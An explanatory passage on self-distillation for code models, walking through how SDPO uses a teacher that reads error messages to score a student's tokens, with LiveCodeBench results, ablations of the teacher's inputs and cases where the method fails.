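Suppose the student gives square brackets a 90% probability and `.get` 10% after the word `seen` on line 4. Given the error message "KeyError: 7", the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. The advantage is then log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, for the brackets and log(0.7/0.1), or +1.95, for `.get`. The student and teacher agree on the line that creates the dictionary, so the advantage there is about 0.

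This is what the KeyError program needs, and it works even if all sixteen rollouts crash. Unlike RLTF's line penalty, SDPO can also favour `seen.get`, because it scores tokens the student didn't write. In principle, it could also fix the other two-sum program, which never stores positions, by raising the probability of `seen[x] = i` at the point where the student stopped. These corrections all depend on the teacher interpreting the error correctly.

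Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent LiveCodeBench questions, with three random seeds. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 27.9% before training, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used a random half of each question's tests, and the final scores used all of them. Training and final scoring appear to have used the same questions, so the comparison with GRPO is fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

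The teacher can receive two kinds of help: a correct program from the same group, if there is one, and the output from running the failed program. A separate comparison gives the best score up to step 60 for each kind of help.

| What the teacher reads | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Test output or error message only | 39.9% |
| A correct program from the group only | 42.6% |
| Both kinds of help | 48.3% |
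| Both, plus the student's failed program | 44.5% |

SDPO's standard prompt includes the error message only when the group contains no correct program. If this comparison used the same prompt, the gain from 42.6% to 48.3% comes from groups in which every program failed. It would then be the most direct evidence so far that a code model can learn from such groups. Including the failed program in the teacher's prompt made results worse because it biased the teacher toward that program.

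A test on single hard questions supports the same conclusion. Hübotter and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench questions that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries. They updated the model after each failed attempt, before it had any correct solution to learn from. The model needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or ordinary revision to reach the same chance of success.

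### When self-teaching fails

A weak model can't make good use of its own error messages. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank on smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yao's model, with a third as many parameters, did no better with feedback than without. For the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B), averaging the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO, worked better than SDPO alone. For the 8B model, adding GRPO slightly lowered the score.

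The teacher can also drift. If it changes with the student at every update, errors in its judgement feed back into it. In the experiment, training this way peaked at 36.1% and eventually broke down. Training with a teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and training with one held close to its starting point reached 50.6%.

Feedback may add little when the reward is already detailed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried SDPO on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast GPU programs, where measured speed gives a finely graded score. The model scored 26.3% when the teacher was given compile results and error traces, and 30.4% when the teacher was given only the prompt. The version without feedback scored higher with all three random seeds, but one version or the other would do so a quarter of the time even if feedback made no difference.

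Later methods vary what the teacher reads. I-SDPO shows it a known solution, but only for groups in which every attempt failed. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes SD-Zero, in which the model revises its own answer using only whether that answer was right. For the KeyError program, the model would have to find the bad lookup without the error message that identifies it.
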